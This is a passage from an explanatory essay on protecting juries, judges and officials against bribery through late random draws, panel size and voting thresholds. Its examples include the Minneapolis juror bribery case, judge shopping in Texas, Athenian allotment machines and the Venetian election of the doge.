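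On the evening of Sunday 2 June, the day before closing arguments were due to finish, Ali gave a relative of the juror a gift bag containing 120,000 dollars and promised more for an acquittal. Farah filmed the delivery as proof for the others. When the juror came home, she called the police. The next day the judge halted closing arguments and dismissed the juror. FOX 9's *Man who bribed Feeding Our Future juror has been sentenced* reported that the judge also sequestered the rest of the jury. The judge then had to dismiss a second juror, who had heard about the bribe from a relative. Alternates replaced both, and the jury convicted five of the seven defendants.

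Said Farah was one of the two defendants the jury acquitted, and he would have gone free if he had not taken part in the bribery. He had helped to gather the cash and later deleted the video, and he pleaded guilty to his part in August 2025. A judge sentenced him to more than six years in prison and fined him 40,000 dollars, according to CBS News' *Man who pleaded guilty in scheme to bribe Feeding Our Future juror sentenced*.

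The other four also pleaded guilty. Abdulkarim Farah received 57 months, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota's *First Defendant Sentenced for Scheme to Bribe Feeding Our Future Juror*. Nur received five years on top of ten for the fraud. On 22 July 2026 Abdiaziz Farah, the third defendant in the plot, received ten years on top of 28 for the fraud. Ali, the last of the five to be sentenced, received four years, according to CBS News' *Woman who delivered cash in Feeding Our Future juror bribery scheme*.

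The trial survived because the juror was honest and there were alternates to replace her. Withholding the jurors' names from the public didn't stop the defendants, who could see them, and the jury was sequestered only after the attempt. But the case supports Bagg's point that bribers have little time to reach people who serve briefly. The group had about six weeks to corrupt a stranger, could not safely speak to her, and paid a go-between who falsely claimed she had agreed. A company that deals with the same licensing officer for ten years has plenty of time and can speak to the officer routinely. One failed attempt is weak evidence of how often bribery succeeds, since jurors who accept bribes don't report them.

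### Trial without a jury

Where these protections would not be enough, English law lets the prosecution ask for a trial by judge alone, under section 44 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, in force since 2006. The prosecution must show that there is a "real and present danger" of jury tampering and that, even with police protection and other reasonable steps, tampering would remain so likely that justice requires a trial without a jury.

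The first such trial concerned an armed robbery at a Heathrow warehouse in February 2004, in which the robbers took 1.75 million pounds. Three trials had already failed to settle the case, and the third had collapsed in 2008 after what the judge called a serious attempt to tamper with the jury. In June 2009 the Court of Appeal ordered a trial without a jury. Guarding jurors would have taken dozens of police officers for months, and the court doubted that this would protect them from pressure through their families. Mr Justice Treacy heard the case alone and in March 2010 convicted all four defendants, John Twomey, Peter Blake, Barry Hibberd and Glenn Cameron.

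The main objection is that a defendant can lose his jury because of evidence he has never seen. That happened in the Heathrow case, where the prosecution kept some of the material on tampering secret. Two of the defendants complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected their complaint in 2013, ruling that the European Convention does not guarantee a jury and that the procedure had enough safeguards. English judges have treated the power as a last resort. In 2010 the Court of Appeal quashed another order for trial by judge alone, partly because the trial would last only about two weeks and the police could reasonably protect jurors for that long.

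Trial by judge alone replaces twelve strangers with one official whose name everyone knows. This makes sense only if a judge, who has a career and a pension to lose, is harder to corrupt or frighten than a jury, and if the defendant had no say in choosing the judge.

### A pool of one

American plaintiffs can often influence which judge hears their case. Most of the 94 federal district courts assign cases to judges at random, but some limit the draw to the judges of the division, or local courthouse, where the plaintiff files. Where a division has only one judge, the draw has only one name in it, so the plaintiff can choose that judge by filing there (U.S. Courts, *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment*, 2024).

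The best-known example is Amarillo, in the Northern District of Texas, where every case went to Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk. Shanor (2023), in *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness*, describes an advocacy group that incorporated in Amarillo soon after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion nationally. The group sued there to overturn the approval of an abortion drug, and Kacsmaryk, who had publicly criticised *Roe*, ruled in its favour. The Supreme Court unanimously threw the case out in 2024 because the plaintiffs had no standing. The Texas Lawbook quotes a count by Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, of at least 29 suits by Texas against the Biden administration in the state's federal courts, none of them in Austin, where its attorney general has his office.

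Like the Crown in Stephen College's case, the plaintiffs take their case to a place where they expect whoever decides it to favor them. This doesn't require a bribe or a dishonest judge. The divisions exist for a good reason, because people in remote areas need a courthouse nearby and judges who know the community, but that reason is much weaker when a ruling would apply to the whole country.

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, said that district courts "should" draw from all the judges in the district when a civil suit seeks to block or compel a state or federal policy statewide or nationwide. Its *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) also covers plaintiffs who file a narrow claim and broaden it after getting the judge they want. It suggests returning such a case to the clerk for a new draw if the change comes within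 thirty days or before any significant steps in the case.

The policy was weak because it told courts only what they "should" do. By statute, each district court divides up its own work, and the Judicial Conference (2024) assured judges in a covering memo that the policy did not impair their discretion. Republican senators, among them Mitch McConnell, wrote to several chief judges that the policy was not legislation. The judges of the Northern District of Texas met on 27 March and kept their rules, according to the Daily Journal's *Texas judges reject US Courts' anti-judge-shopping guidelines* (2024). In April Schumer and McConnell introduced rival bills. McConnell's would have limited how far an injunction could reach, as The Texas Tribune's *With an eye on Amarillo courthouse, U.S. senators push to stop federal judge shopping* (2024) reported. This would have made a friendly judge less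 useful to the plaintiff without changing how the court picks one.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas then moved further from a draw at the end of 2024, when a single judge, Wes Hendrix, began taking all the cases in its Lubbock, Abilene and San Angelo divisions (Bloomberg Law's *Sole Judge to Hear All Cases in Three North Texas Divisions* (2025)). In Dallas, the same court assigns cases at random among ten judges with fixed shares under its *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026). Its chief judge, Reed O'Connor, gets 5 per cent of the civil cases there.

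By December 2025 the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2025) was still studying random assignment and monitoring which courts had adopted the guidance. In July 2026 a Republican senator, Eric Schmitt, introduced a bill to require random assignment in district and appeals courts. He named it the BOASBERG Act, after a judge in Washington, D.C., whom he accuses of bias. Bublé (2026) reported in *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* that court observers doubted it would make much difference. The federal government had also begun to use the Texas divisions. In KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy decisions* (2026), the *New York Times* reporter Mattathias Schwartz observes that the Trump administration objects to single judges deciding national policy when it loses, but files in North Texas to get the same kind of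 ruling in its favour. Both parties can see the fault, but each has something to lose from repairing it while friendly judges sit where it can file.

A court can fix the problem quickly, and perhaps undo the fix just as quickly, as the Western District of Texas showed in 2022. So many patent owners were filing in Waco that in July the chief judge ordered a random draw among twelve judges for every patent case filed there. Filings in the district slowed significantly, according to Porter Hedges' *Is More Big Change Afoot in the Western District of Texas' Patent Docket?*. In November, days before stepping back from full-time service, the chief judge issued another order that arguably cancelled the first.

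Litigants can also get round a draw from a large pool by filing again, as the haulage firm could with its licence application. In Chicago, companies sue long lists of online sellers in a single case for selling counterfeits, and the court assigns each case to a judge at random. Fackrell (2026), in *Judge Shopping & Schedule A (Guest Blog Post)*, describes how some companies that draw a sceptical judge drop every seller but one from the suit, then file a new case against the rest to get a new judge. They do this several times if necessary.

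Some plaintiffs told the court that they were only adapting to judges' differing views on how many sellers may share a case. Some judges have imposed sanctions anyway. Fackrell reports that at least some plaintiffs have since begun cutting the case to one seller, waiting a while and then dropping that one too. So much of the record is sealed that she could not tell where the claims went next.

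## Timing the draw and limiting each office: Athens

In the 330s BC, Athens drew its jurors on the day of the trial, decided which of them would hear which case only when the courtrooms were full, and had their verdict before they went home. A defendant therefore had only part of a morning to corrupt a juror he could identify, whereas the defendants in the Minneapolis fraud trial had about six weeks.

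The fullest description is in the *Athenian Constitution*, which Aristotle or one of his students wrote around 330 BC. Its last chapters follow the jurors from the entrance to the counting of the votes. Conover (2014), in *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms*, counts at least four places where the work explains what kind of cheating a rule was meant to stop.

### A court day, step by step

Each year the Athenians drew a pool of 6,000 jurors. Aristotle says that any citizen over thirty could serve unless he owed money to the state or had lost his civil rights. Those who wanted to sit on a given day went to the courts in the morning, where each of the city's ten tribes had its own entrance. The nine archons, senior magistrates, each ran that day's draw for his own tribe, and a clerk ran it for the tenth.

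Every juror brought a boxwood ticket showing his name, his father's name, his deme (home village or district) and one of the first ten letters of the alphabet. The letter placed him in one of ten sections of his tribe. At the entrance he dropped the ticket into the chest marked with his letter. The name made it hard for anyone else to serve in his place, and the single letter meant that he could enter the draw only once.

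A servant shook the chests, and the archon drew one ticket from each. The ten men whose tickets came out automatically served as jurors and became the day's ticket-hangers. Each of them took the tickets from his own chest and hung them in a column on the allotment machine, the *kleroterion*. Aristotle explains that a permanent ticket-hanger might have tampered with the result. A man drawn a moment earlier had no time to make a deal with anyone, and he handled only one column.

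The allotment machine was an upright slab with rows of slots. Each tribe had two machines with five columns each, so every row held tickets from five different sections. The archon filled a tube at the side with black and white dice, using one white die for every five jurors he needed, and released them one at a time. A white die selected all five men in a row, and a black one sent all five home. If 600 men of a tribe turned up and the city needed 200, each machine would hold 60 rows of tickets and the archon would load it with 20 white dice and 40 black. The tickets were already in place when the dice came out, so the man who hung them could not help his friends by choosing their row.

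A juror selected by the machine still did not know which court he would sit in. He drew a counter from a vase, marked with the letter of one of the courts sitting that day. He showed it to the archon, who threw his ticket into the chest for that court. According to Aristotle, this kept jurors from choosing their own court and anyone else from gathering his preferred jurors in one place.

A bribed juror might still have tried to slip into a different courtroom, so an attendant checked his counter again and gave him a staff in the colour painted above the door of his assigned court. If he entered another room, the staff's colour would have shown that he did not belong there. Servants also carried his ticket to the assigned court, where officials later used it to call him up for his pay.

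Once the courts were full, two archons chosen by lot assigned a magistrate to each court by drawing the court's colour from one box and the magistrate's name from another. Magistrates brought their own cases to trial, so litigants also learned at this point which jurors would judge them. The presiding magistrate then drew lots among the jurors to choose one man to run the water clock, which timed the speeches, and four to count the votes. A litigant could not bribe the timekeeper in advance for extra minutes, because nobody yet knew who he would be.

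After the speeches, each juror received two bronze ballots with a stem through the middle. The hollow stem was a vote for the prosecutor and the solid one a vote for the defendant. Officials handed them out in front of the litigants, so that nobody could get two of the same kind. The juror covered the stems with his hand so that a briber could not see how he voted. He dropped the ballot he wanted to count into a bronze urn, whose lid let in only one ballot at a time, and put the other into a wooden urn. He got the token for his fee of three obols (half a drachma) only when he voted. Aristotle adds that attendants then emptied the bronze urn onto a board with a hole for every ballot, in full view of everyone.

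Demont recounts that in the 1930s the American archaeologist Sterling Dow noticed the word *kleroterion*, which scholars had taken to mean a room, on marble blocks with rows of slots, and worked out how the machine functioned. Papazarkadas, in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures*, points out that most surviving Athenian machines are Hellenistic, from the centuries after Alexander the Great. Only one has a firm date, 162/1 BC. Demont thinks that the machines of the early fourth century were probably wooden. The *Athenian Constitution* mentions the columns and the dice, but the evidence for the slots and the tube comes from stones carved more than 150 years later.

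It is also unclear how jurors got their letters. *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, a conference abstract, argues that the letters followed home districts, so that on average a court balanced men from the city, the coast and the interior. If neighbours shared a letter, their tickets were in the same column and could never be chosen by the same die. Dow had assumed that the letters were random, and was puzzled that the Athenians used five columns when ten would have been quicker.

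### From known panels to a daily draw

The Athenians reached this procedure in stages, after simpler ones had failed. In Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, staged in 422 BC, the chorus consists of elderly jurors, old comrades in arms who go to court together. According to the abstract, this suggests that the Athenians then assigned jurors to a particular court for a long period. The 6,000 jurors were already chosen by lot, but a defendant could find out well in advance which of them would try his case.

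In 409 BC a general called Anytus, who later helped prosecute Socrates, was tried for losing the fort of Pylos. According to Aristotle, he won acquittal by bribing the jury, the first Athenian to do so. Aristotle mentions this right after the complaint that jury pay, introduced by Pericles, had filled the courts with common people. Low income may have made some jurors cheaper to bribe, but Anytus also needed to know whom to approach. Papakonstantinou (2012), in *Jurors (dikastai) in Athenian Judiciary Binding Curses*, says the scandal may have contributed to the next reform, which scholars date to about the same year.

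After that reform, officials drew lots every morning to assign groups of jurors to courts. A briber could no longer tell which group would hear his case, but he still knew who belonged to each. Some jurors also improved their chances of sitting by getting extra tickets for other sections. In *Ploutos*, from 388 BC, Aristophanes mentions men who have got themselves "many letters", meaning several such tickets. If officials called four of the ten sections on a given day, a man with one ticket would have a 40 per cent chance of sitting, and a man with three would have an 83 per cent chance. Many of these men probably wanted only the fee, but the same trick would help a juror get into a case where somebody was paying for votes.

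This evidence comes from comedy, so it shows that audiences recognised the trick, but not how common it was. Around 378 BC the Athenians introduced bronze tickets and, around the same time, began to draw jurors individually instead of in groups. A few years later the comic poet Eubulus described jurors going to their courts "one by one" and joked that allotment machines were for sale in the marketplace. According to the abstract, jurors could still get spare tickets even after the change to bronze.

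| Period | What the Athenians drew | What a briber could know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Until about 409 BC | The year's 6,000 jurors, who then sat in a fixed court | Who would sit in a given court |
| About 409 to 378 BC | Each morning, a court for every group | Who would sit together, but not where |
| From about 378 BC | Each morning, a court for every juror separately | Who was in the year's pool |

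### The price of paying too early

If all 6,000 jurors turn up and a trial needs a panel of 501, a man who took a bribe the night before has about a one-in-twelve chance of sitting on that panel. If the city needs roughly 2,000 jurors that day, he has a one-in-three chance of being picked by the allotment machine, and the counter drawn from the vase then assigns him to one of four courts. A briber who pays before the draw therefore has to pay about twelve men for each one who will hear his case.

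Suppose a defendant expects to lose by 271 votes to 230. Changing 21 votes would win him the case by 251 to 250. If he knew the panel, he could pay 21 men. Before the draw, he would have to pay about 252 to get 21 of them onto the panel on average, and he would fall short almost half the time. To be about 95 per cent sure of 21, he would have to pay roughly 350. (He would need still more in practice, because some of those he paid would have voted for him anyway.)

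At a drachma each, twice the daily fee, that comes to 350 drachmas, which a rich man facing execution would surely have found. Keeping 350 men quiet would have been much harder. If each is as likely to report the offer as the employees in the licensing example, at one in a hundred, the chance that somebody does is about 97 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for 21 men. Paying only those who reached the panel would save money but not reduce that risk. Conover notes that the penalty for bribing a jury was death, and that any citizen could prosecute.

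In 388 BC a prosecutor claimed that two men accused of embezzlement, Philocrates and Ergocles, had boasted around the city that they had bribed more than 2,100 potential jurors. If they had bribed that many, a panel of 501 would have included about 175 bribed jurors, and the two men would have needed fewer than a quarter of the other votes to win. Papakonstantinou warns that prosecutors exaggerated, but does not think historians can dismiss all such claims.

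The one-in-twelve figure also assumes that everyone turns up. Lanni cites the historian Mogens Hansen's estimate that the city needed 1,500 to 2,000 jurors on each of 175 to 225 court days a year. If only 3,000 men came on a typical morning, the odds would be one in six, and a briber could improve them by approaching the regulars. The pool stayed the same for the whole year, so a politician who expected several trials could benefit from the same bribes more than once. Papakonstantinou adds that men who lived in or near the city may have been overrepresented.

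Drawing late also moved the attempts to influence jurors closer to the trial. Papakonstantinou finds signs in speeches from the 340s and 330s that litigants tried to reach jurors in the short gap between the lottery and the start of the hearing. He still concludes that large-scale jury bribery made little sense after the Athenians began drawing jurors individually. The allegations continued into the 340s, so the picture book *Life, Death and Litigation in the Athenian Agora* goes too far in claiming that large juries picked by lot "precluded bribery or corruption".

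The curses that litigants wrote on lead tablets offer a little support for the view that the writers did not know who would judge them. Many tablets name opponents and their supporters, but Papakonstantinou knows of only three from Athens that mention jurors, and none of these names an individual juror. The word for jurors is partly missing in two of the three, and curses may rarely mention jurors for other reasons.

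The city that licenses waste sites could copy the late draw without copying the 501 jurors. If it assigns an application to one of its five officers on the day the haulage firm files it, the firm has months to bribe him. If it draws the officer on the morning of the decision, the firm has to bribe all five, or bribe one and accept a one-in-five chance that he is drawn. But a draw that late leaves the officer no time to read the file and the city no time to check whether he is related to the applicant. Both problems mattered less in Athens, because litigants presented their whole case in a day and one cousin among 501 jurors had little effect. A city that has one officer decide each application would do better to have its permanent staff prepare the file and to announce the officer a day or two before the hearing.

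### A year in office

Most Athenian officials served for a year, which gave a briber much more time than he had with a jury. The Council of 500, with fifty members from each tribe, was especially worth influencing because the citizens' Assembly could vote only on matters the Council had already considered. Each tribe's fifty members ran the Council's daily business for a tenth of the year, in an order decided by lot. A president drawn by lot from these fifty held the state seal and the keys to the treasuries for one night and one day, and no one could be president twice. Whenever the Council or Assembly met, the president drew lots to choose nine chairmen, one from each of the other tribes, and then one of the nine to preside. Anyone who wanted to bribe the presiding chairman therefore had little time to do it, as with a jury.

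The Athenians gave most administrative work to boards, usually of ten men, one from each tribe. One board looked after the treasures of Athena, and another leased out mines and the right to collect taxes. An official who took a bribe had nine colleagues who might notice, and much of the work took place in front of the Council. Aristotle describes how the receivers of public money crossed off each payment in the Council's presence. The next day they read out how they had divided the money and asked whether anyone knew of any wrongdoing.

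A citizen could hold each civilian office only once, but could serve on the Council twice. Over thirty years the Council had 15,000 places to fill, so at least 7,500 different men had to serve. Demont says the city had at least 30,000 male citizens. He also sees evidence of this rotation in the surviving bronze tickets, many of which have a new name engraved over an old one. Rotation removed the temptation to seek reappointment, but it also created the one Landa and Pevnick describe, to sell favours before leaving office for good.

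Athens checked officials before, during and after their year in office. Before taking office, each went through a public scrutiny, which did not test whether he could do the job. Examiners asked prospective archons who their parents and grandparents were, where their family tomb was, and whether they treated their parents well, paid their taxes and had done their military service. They then asked whether anyone wished to accuse the candidate. If nobody did, a single examiner used to cast the vote that approved him. By Aristotle's time all the examiners had to vote, so that they could still reject a dishonest candidate who had got rid of his accusers. The archons also swore not to accept gifts in connection with their duties, and to dedicate a golden statue if they did.

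The Assembly voted ten times a year on whether the magistrates were doing their work properly, and ten members of the Council, chosen by lot, audited the magistrates' accounts just as often. After his year in office, every official had to submit his accounts to ten other auditors, also chosen by lot, and a court of 501 jurors judged the result. For three days after an official passed this audit, other officials sat in the marketplace to receive further complaints about him.

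An official convicted of embezzlement or bribery had to pay ten times the sum. If there was no other penalty, taking a bribe lost money on average whenever the chance of conviction was above one in ten. Conover adds that the jury could impose death for bribery instead. In public prosecutions generally, an accuser who won less than a fifth of the votes was fined nearly a year and a half of a skilled worker's wages, which discouraged people from using these trials to harass their enemies.

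The Athenians elected their military officers, ambassadors and some treasurers instead of choosing them by lot. Military officers could serve as often as voters wished, and Pericles was re-elected general fifteen times. But Aristotle complains that the generals elected in the mid-fifth century had no military experience and owed their posts to their family's reputation, and that expeditions repeatedly lost two or three thousand men.

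### How much credit the lot deserves

The Athenians used lots almost everywhere, and in several places the lots did not prevent corruption. The demes once filled some of the offices assigned by lot, but they "used to sell the elections", in Aristotle's words. As in Glarus, the lot alone did not stop the sale of offices. The city kept the lot but moved the draw to the tribes, which contained about fourteen demes each on average. It still let the demes choose members of the Council, its most important board.

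The list of citizens was another weak point, because it determined who could enter any draw. Conover reports that Athens re-enrolled its entire citizen body in 346/5 BC because people feared that foreign residents had got onto the registers through corrupt trials.

The Council used to judge the plans for public buildings and the contract for the city's robe for Athena. People came to think it showed favouritism, so the city transferred these decisions to a jury. Both bodies were chosen by lot, but councillors served for a year and everyone knew who they were, whereas jurors served for a day. Aristotle does not say whether the jury did better, and the charge of favouritism may have been unfair. Still, the transfer is the closest thing in his account to a comparison between two kinds of lottery, and it suggests that the Athenians trusted a late draw more than selection by lot alone.

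Much of the courts' protection against bribery came from the timing of the draw, the number of jurors and the secret ballot. The lot was still necessary, because an official who picked 501 men by hand on the morning of a trial would have been the obvious person to bribe. The lot mattered less for offices, because once a man had drawn his office, audits, shared boards and the threat of prosecution had to keep him honest, and a city could apply all of these to officials it elected or appointed.

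Conover thinks no one can measure the absolute effect of these rules on bribery, but argues that over time they moved Athens towards less disruptive forms of corruption. In *Lessons from Athenians’ Efforts to Define Corruption* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2021), he writes that, in his view, the Athenians did not succeed in reducing bribery, despite holding several bribery trials a year. But he credits these public trials, which any citizen could start, with helping to build democracy.

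Even the number of trials is a poor measure of the number of bribes. Athenian law defined bribery as taking gifts "to the harm of the people", so a bad result could look like evidence of a bribe. Conover cites the general Timotheus, whom a jury convicted of bribery after he failed to help a fellow general.

Most of the officials whom Conover names in such cases were generals and ambassadors, whom the Athenians elected. This does not show that officials chosen by lot were more honest, even though both groups faced the same scrutiny and audit. Ancient writers were far more interested in famous commanders than in inspectors of weights and measures, and nobody would have offered a market inspector as much as a foreign king could offer an ambassador.

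## Choosing how many to draw and how they vote: Venice

The Athenians could seat 501 jurors because thousands of men were willing to serve and a trial lasted only a day. The city that licenses waste sites might find nine people for a licensing panel, or twenty-five for an important case. It also has to decide how many of them must agree, and both numbers affect what someone can achieve by bribing panel members.

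Suppose there are n people in the pool and a briber has bought m of them before the draw. The city draws a panel of c people, and a decision needs t votes. The briber can dictate the decision if at least t of his people are on the panel. The chance of that is

P = the sum, for every x from t to c, of C(m, x) × C(n − m, c − x) ÷ C(n, c)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Each term is the chance of drawing exactly x corrupt people. It multiplies the ways of choosing them by the ways of filling the other seats with honest people, and divides by the number of possible panels. This is the hypergeometric distribution. When the pool is much larger than the panel, the simpler binomial formula is close enough. It uses only the corrupt share of the pool, q = m/n, and each term becomes C(c, x) × qˣ × (1 − q)ᶜ⁻ˣ.

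If the haulage firm has bribed 60 of the city's 200 qualified employees, or 30 per cent, and the city draws nine of the 200 to decide by majority, the firm needs five of the nine. Its chance of getting them is 9.4 per cent by the exact formula and 9.9 per cent by the binomial one. The binomial figure falls to 1.7 per cent with a panel of 25 and to about 0.4 per cent with a panel of 41.

Larger panels help less as the corrupt share of the pool approaches half. If the firm has bought 40 per cent of the pool, it controls a nine-member panel 27 per cent of the time and a 41-member panel 10 per cent of the time. If it has bought 60 per cent, its chance of control rises from 73 per cent with nine members to 90 per cent with 41. Larger panels resemble the pool more closely, which helps only if most of the pool is honest.

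Nobody knows in advance what share of the pool is corrupt, and using an average can mislead. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that nobody in the pool has taken money and a one-in-four chance that 60 per cent have. On average 15 per cent are corrupt, and a city that put 15 per cent into the formula would calculate a 0.6 per cent risk of a corrupt majority on a panel of nine. The real risk is 18 per cent, and enlarging the panel to 41 raises it to 23 per cent.

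The formula also counts only the panels that the firm could control without any honest votes. Honest members disagree, so a briber can often win with fewer bought members. If an application is so finely balanced that each honest member votes as if tossing a coin, two bought members out of nine raise the firm's chance of winning from 50 to 77 per cent.

### One juror in twenty

Requiring a jury to be unanimous makes a conviction harder to buy, but it lets one corrupt juror prevent a verdict. If 5 per cent of the pool is corrupt, the chance that all twelve jurors are corrupt is too small to matter, so nobody can buy a conviction this way. But the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. When the juror George Pape sold his vote to John Gotti, he could guarantee at least a hung jury.

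England has accepted verdicts of ten to two since 1967, and Roy Jenkins, then home secretary, gave jury tampering as one reason for the change. Under that rule a briber needs three jurors to block a verdict. If 5 per cent of the pool is corrupt, the chance that he has at least three falls to 2 per cent. The drawback is that a jury can convict someone whom two honest jurors believe to be innocent.

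If t of c members must agree, a briber needs t votes to get a decision and c − t + 1 to stop one. Raising t makes decisions harder to get and easier to stop. The table gives the odds when 30 per cent of a large pool is corrupt.

| Panel | Votes needed | Briber can force a decision | Briber can block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 9 | 7 | 0.4% | 54% |
| 9 | 9 | 0.002% | 96% |
| 25 | 13 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
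| 41 | 21 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 41 | 25 | 0.004% | 7.9% |

The right threshold therefore depends on what the briber wants. The haulage firm wants the panel to grant a licence, so a rule of seven out of nine protects the city well. If the firm already has a licence and the panel is deciding whether to revoke it, the same rule protects the firm. A city could require seven votes to grant a licence but only five to revoke one. These odds are for a single draw, and if a panel keeps its members for many decisions, all of those decisions depend on that one draw.

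A bribed member's veto is most useful when the briber benefits from deadlock. A hung jury, for example, saves the defendant from conviction, at least until a retrial. If the members must continue until they agree, a lone holdout has to persuade or outlast the rest, and he may achieve very little. Venice combined small panels, high voting thresholds and pressure to reach agreement in a single procedure.

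### Ten rounds to choose a doge

Medieval Venice was a republic of merchant nobles. Its Great Council had about 480 members in 1268 and later more than two thousand. The doge, the republic's head of state, served for life, and by 1268 the nobles had spent almost a century looking for a safe way to choose him. *Doge* (Da Mosto, 1937) describes the earlier attempts. From about 1172 the Great Council chose eleven electors. From 1178 it chose four men, who named forty electors to choose the doge. Each of the forty needed the approval of three of the four, so anyone who won over three men could choose all forty electors.

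In 1229 the forty electors split evenly between two candidates, and Jacopo Tiepolo became doge by lot. The Venetians then added a forty-first elector. The more elaborate procedure of 1268, which Ruggero Zorzi designed alone or with others, kept the forty-one electors but changed how the republic chose them. This procedure lasted, with small changes, until the republic fell in 1797.

| Round | Method | Result | Approvals each person needed |
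|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 members of the Great Council | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 | – |
| 3 | Vote | 40 new electors | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 | – |
| 5 | Vote | 25 new electors | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 | – |
| 7 | Vote | 45 new electors | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 | – |
| 9 | Vote | 41 new electors | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

Venetians had a rhyme to help them remember the numbers. A chronicle in Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice* describes the first election under this system. Each member of the Great Council took a ball of wax, and thirty of the balls contained parchment marked "Lector". The thirty members who drew these drew again until nine remained. The nine chose forty men, who could come from outside the council. Officials sent for the forty, and a child drew balls from a hat on their behalf. According to the chronicle,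 the fifth round required eight approvals out of twelve, while modern accounts give nine. The forty-one chose Lorenzo Tiepolo, a son of the doge who had won by lot in 1229.

The procedure alternates between drawing lots and voting. A lot cuts a large group down to a small one, so nobody can tell in advance who will be in it. The small group then votes to name a larger one, and the high threshold for each nominee makes it hard to name people whom many members oppose. Mowbray and Gollmann note in *Electing the Doge of Venice* that every threshold before the final round is three quarters of the group, rounded up, so two or three smaller factions cannot join forces to shut out the largest. In a group of nine, for example, a nominee needs seven votes. If three factions held those seven, at least one would have three or more, while any faction left out would have at most two.

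A rule against relatives limited what one clan could gain from a lucky draw. According to modern accounts, no college could contain two members of the same family, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him. Da Mosto, who directed the Venetian state archive, dates the rule for the forty-one, along with a ban on candidates' relatives, only to 1473. In an unrestricted draw, a clan with a tenth of the council's seats would have had about a 5 per cent chance of getting three or more of the first nine places, enough to block every nomination. Allowing only one place per family made this impossible. The rule did not limit a faction that drew supporters from many families.

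A briber who could reach the small colleges after a draw would have had few people to pay, since seven men out of nine could name all forty of the next college, and nine out of eleven could name all of the final forty-one. But in the chronicle, the small groups swear an oath and then choose the next college together, the later ones in a separate room. If later elections kept to this, a briber had very little time between learning a member's name and losing access to him, much as in an Athenian court.

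### What a bought faction could expect

Miranda Mowbray and Dieter Gollmann studied the election of the doge from the perspective of computer security. A network of computers sometimes has to elect one machine as leader, and an attacker who infects just over half the machines can be sure of winning a simple majority vote. Mowbray and Gollmann wanted to know whether the Venetian procedure would do better.

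The model reduces the politics to two factions, each with its own candidate, and nobody changes sides. A faction with enough approvals in a college fills the next one with as many of its own people as it can. If neither faction has enough, they divide the next college in proportion to their strength. The last forty-one decide by majority, not by the 25 votes Venice required. The model leaves out the family rule. A bribed voter joins the briber's faction and stays loyal to it.

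Under these assumptions, the briber's prospects depend on how many of his people are among the first nine. If that number is i, and both factions have at least 43 members, his chance of winning is a fixed number aᵢ. It is zero for two or fewer, 0.1955 for three, 0.3929 for four, 0.6071 for five, 0.8045 for six, and 1 for seven or more. The chance of drawing i bought men comes from the binomial formula, so a briber who has bought a share q of a large electorate wins with probability

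the sum, for i from 0 to 9, of aᵢ × C(9, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)⁹⁻ⁱ

The table compares the results with those of two other methods. In a random ballot, every voter writes down a name, and the name on one slip drawn from an urn wins.

| Share of voters bought | Doge's election | Simple majority of all voters | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0 | 10% |
| 20% | 7% | 0 | 20% |
| 30% | 19% | 0 | 30% |
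| 40% | 33% | 0 | 40% |
| 60% | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 93% | 100% | 80% |

Mowbray and Gollmann measure a procedure's resilience by the share of voters an attacker must corrupt to reach a given chance of success. With a simple majority, that share is just over half for any chance of success. In the doge's election, it is about 23 per cent for a one-in-ten chance and about 77 per cent for a nine-in-ten chance.

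The lots therefore limit a briber who has bought most of the voters, but they also give some chance to one who has bought only a few. If a faction with 30 per cent of the votes wins 19 per cent of the time, its opponents with 70 per cent must win the other 81, so any rule that treats the two sides alike and lowers the first figure must raise the second. If a city can let all 200 employees vote on a licence and believes that most of them are honest, a plain majority vote is safer than any lottery. A lottery makes more sense when that many people cannot all study the file, or when the city fears that someone could buy most of them.

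A simple majority is also vulnerable because some votes are worth far more to a briber than others. If 480 voters are split evenly, the next man to change sides decides the election, and a briber would pay a great deal for him. In the doge's election, one extra vote never adds more than about 0.35 percentage points to a faction's chance of winning. The first few votes add even less. A briber who bought 48 men, a tenth of the council, would have about a one in eighty chance of winning and would have to keep all 48 quiet.

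The model's assumption that honest voters form a single bloc against the briber is more doubtful, because real voters have favourites of their own. Mowbray and Gollmann give an extreme example in which 239 voters support one candidate and the other 241 each support themselves. The 239 win more than half the time because they act together, even though everyone else likes their candidate least. Bribery is a good way to make people act together, so the figures in the table probably make the procedure look more resistant to bribery than it is.

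The model also assumes that the briber pays all his bribes before the first draw. If he could bribe electors later, each extra round would give him another small college to target.

### Whether the later rounds did anything

Mowbray and Gollmann calculated how the number of rounds affected the election of the doge. Each added pair of rounds raises the minority candidate's chance, but by less than the pair before, and two more rounds after the tenth would have made hardly any difference. They also designed a seven-round version that draws nine people from the whole council, has them elect 45, and repeats this until the third group of 45 chooses the doge. Its results differ from those of the ten-round version by less than 0.1 percentage points.

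If bribery were the only concern, a single panel could do almost everything that even those seven rounds do. Suppose Venice had drawn nine nobles and let them choose the doge by simple majority. A faction with 30 per cent of the voters would have won 10 per cent of the time instead of 19, and one with 60 per cent would have won 73 per cent of the time instead of 67. The differences are modest and involve the same trade-off as before.

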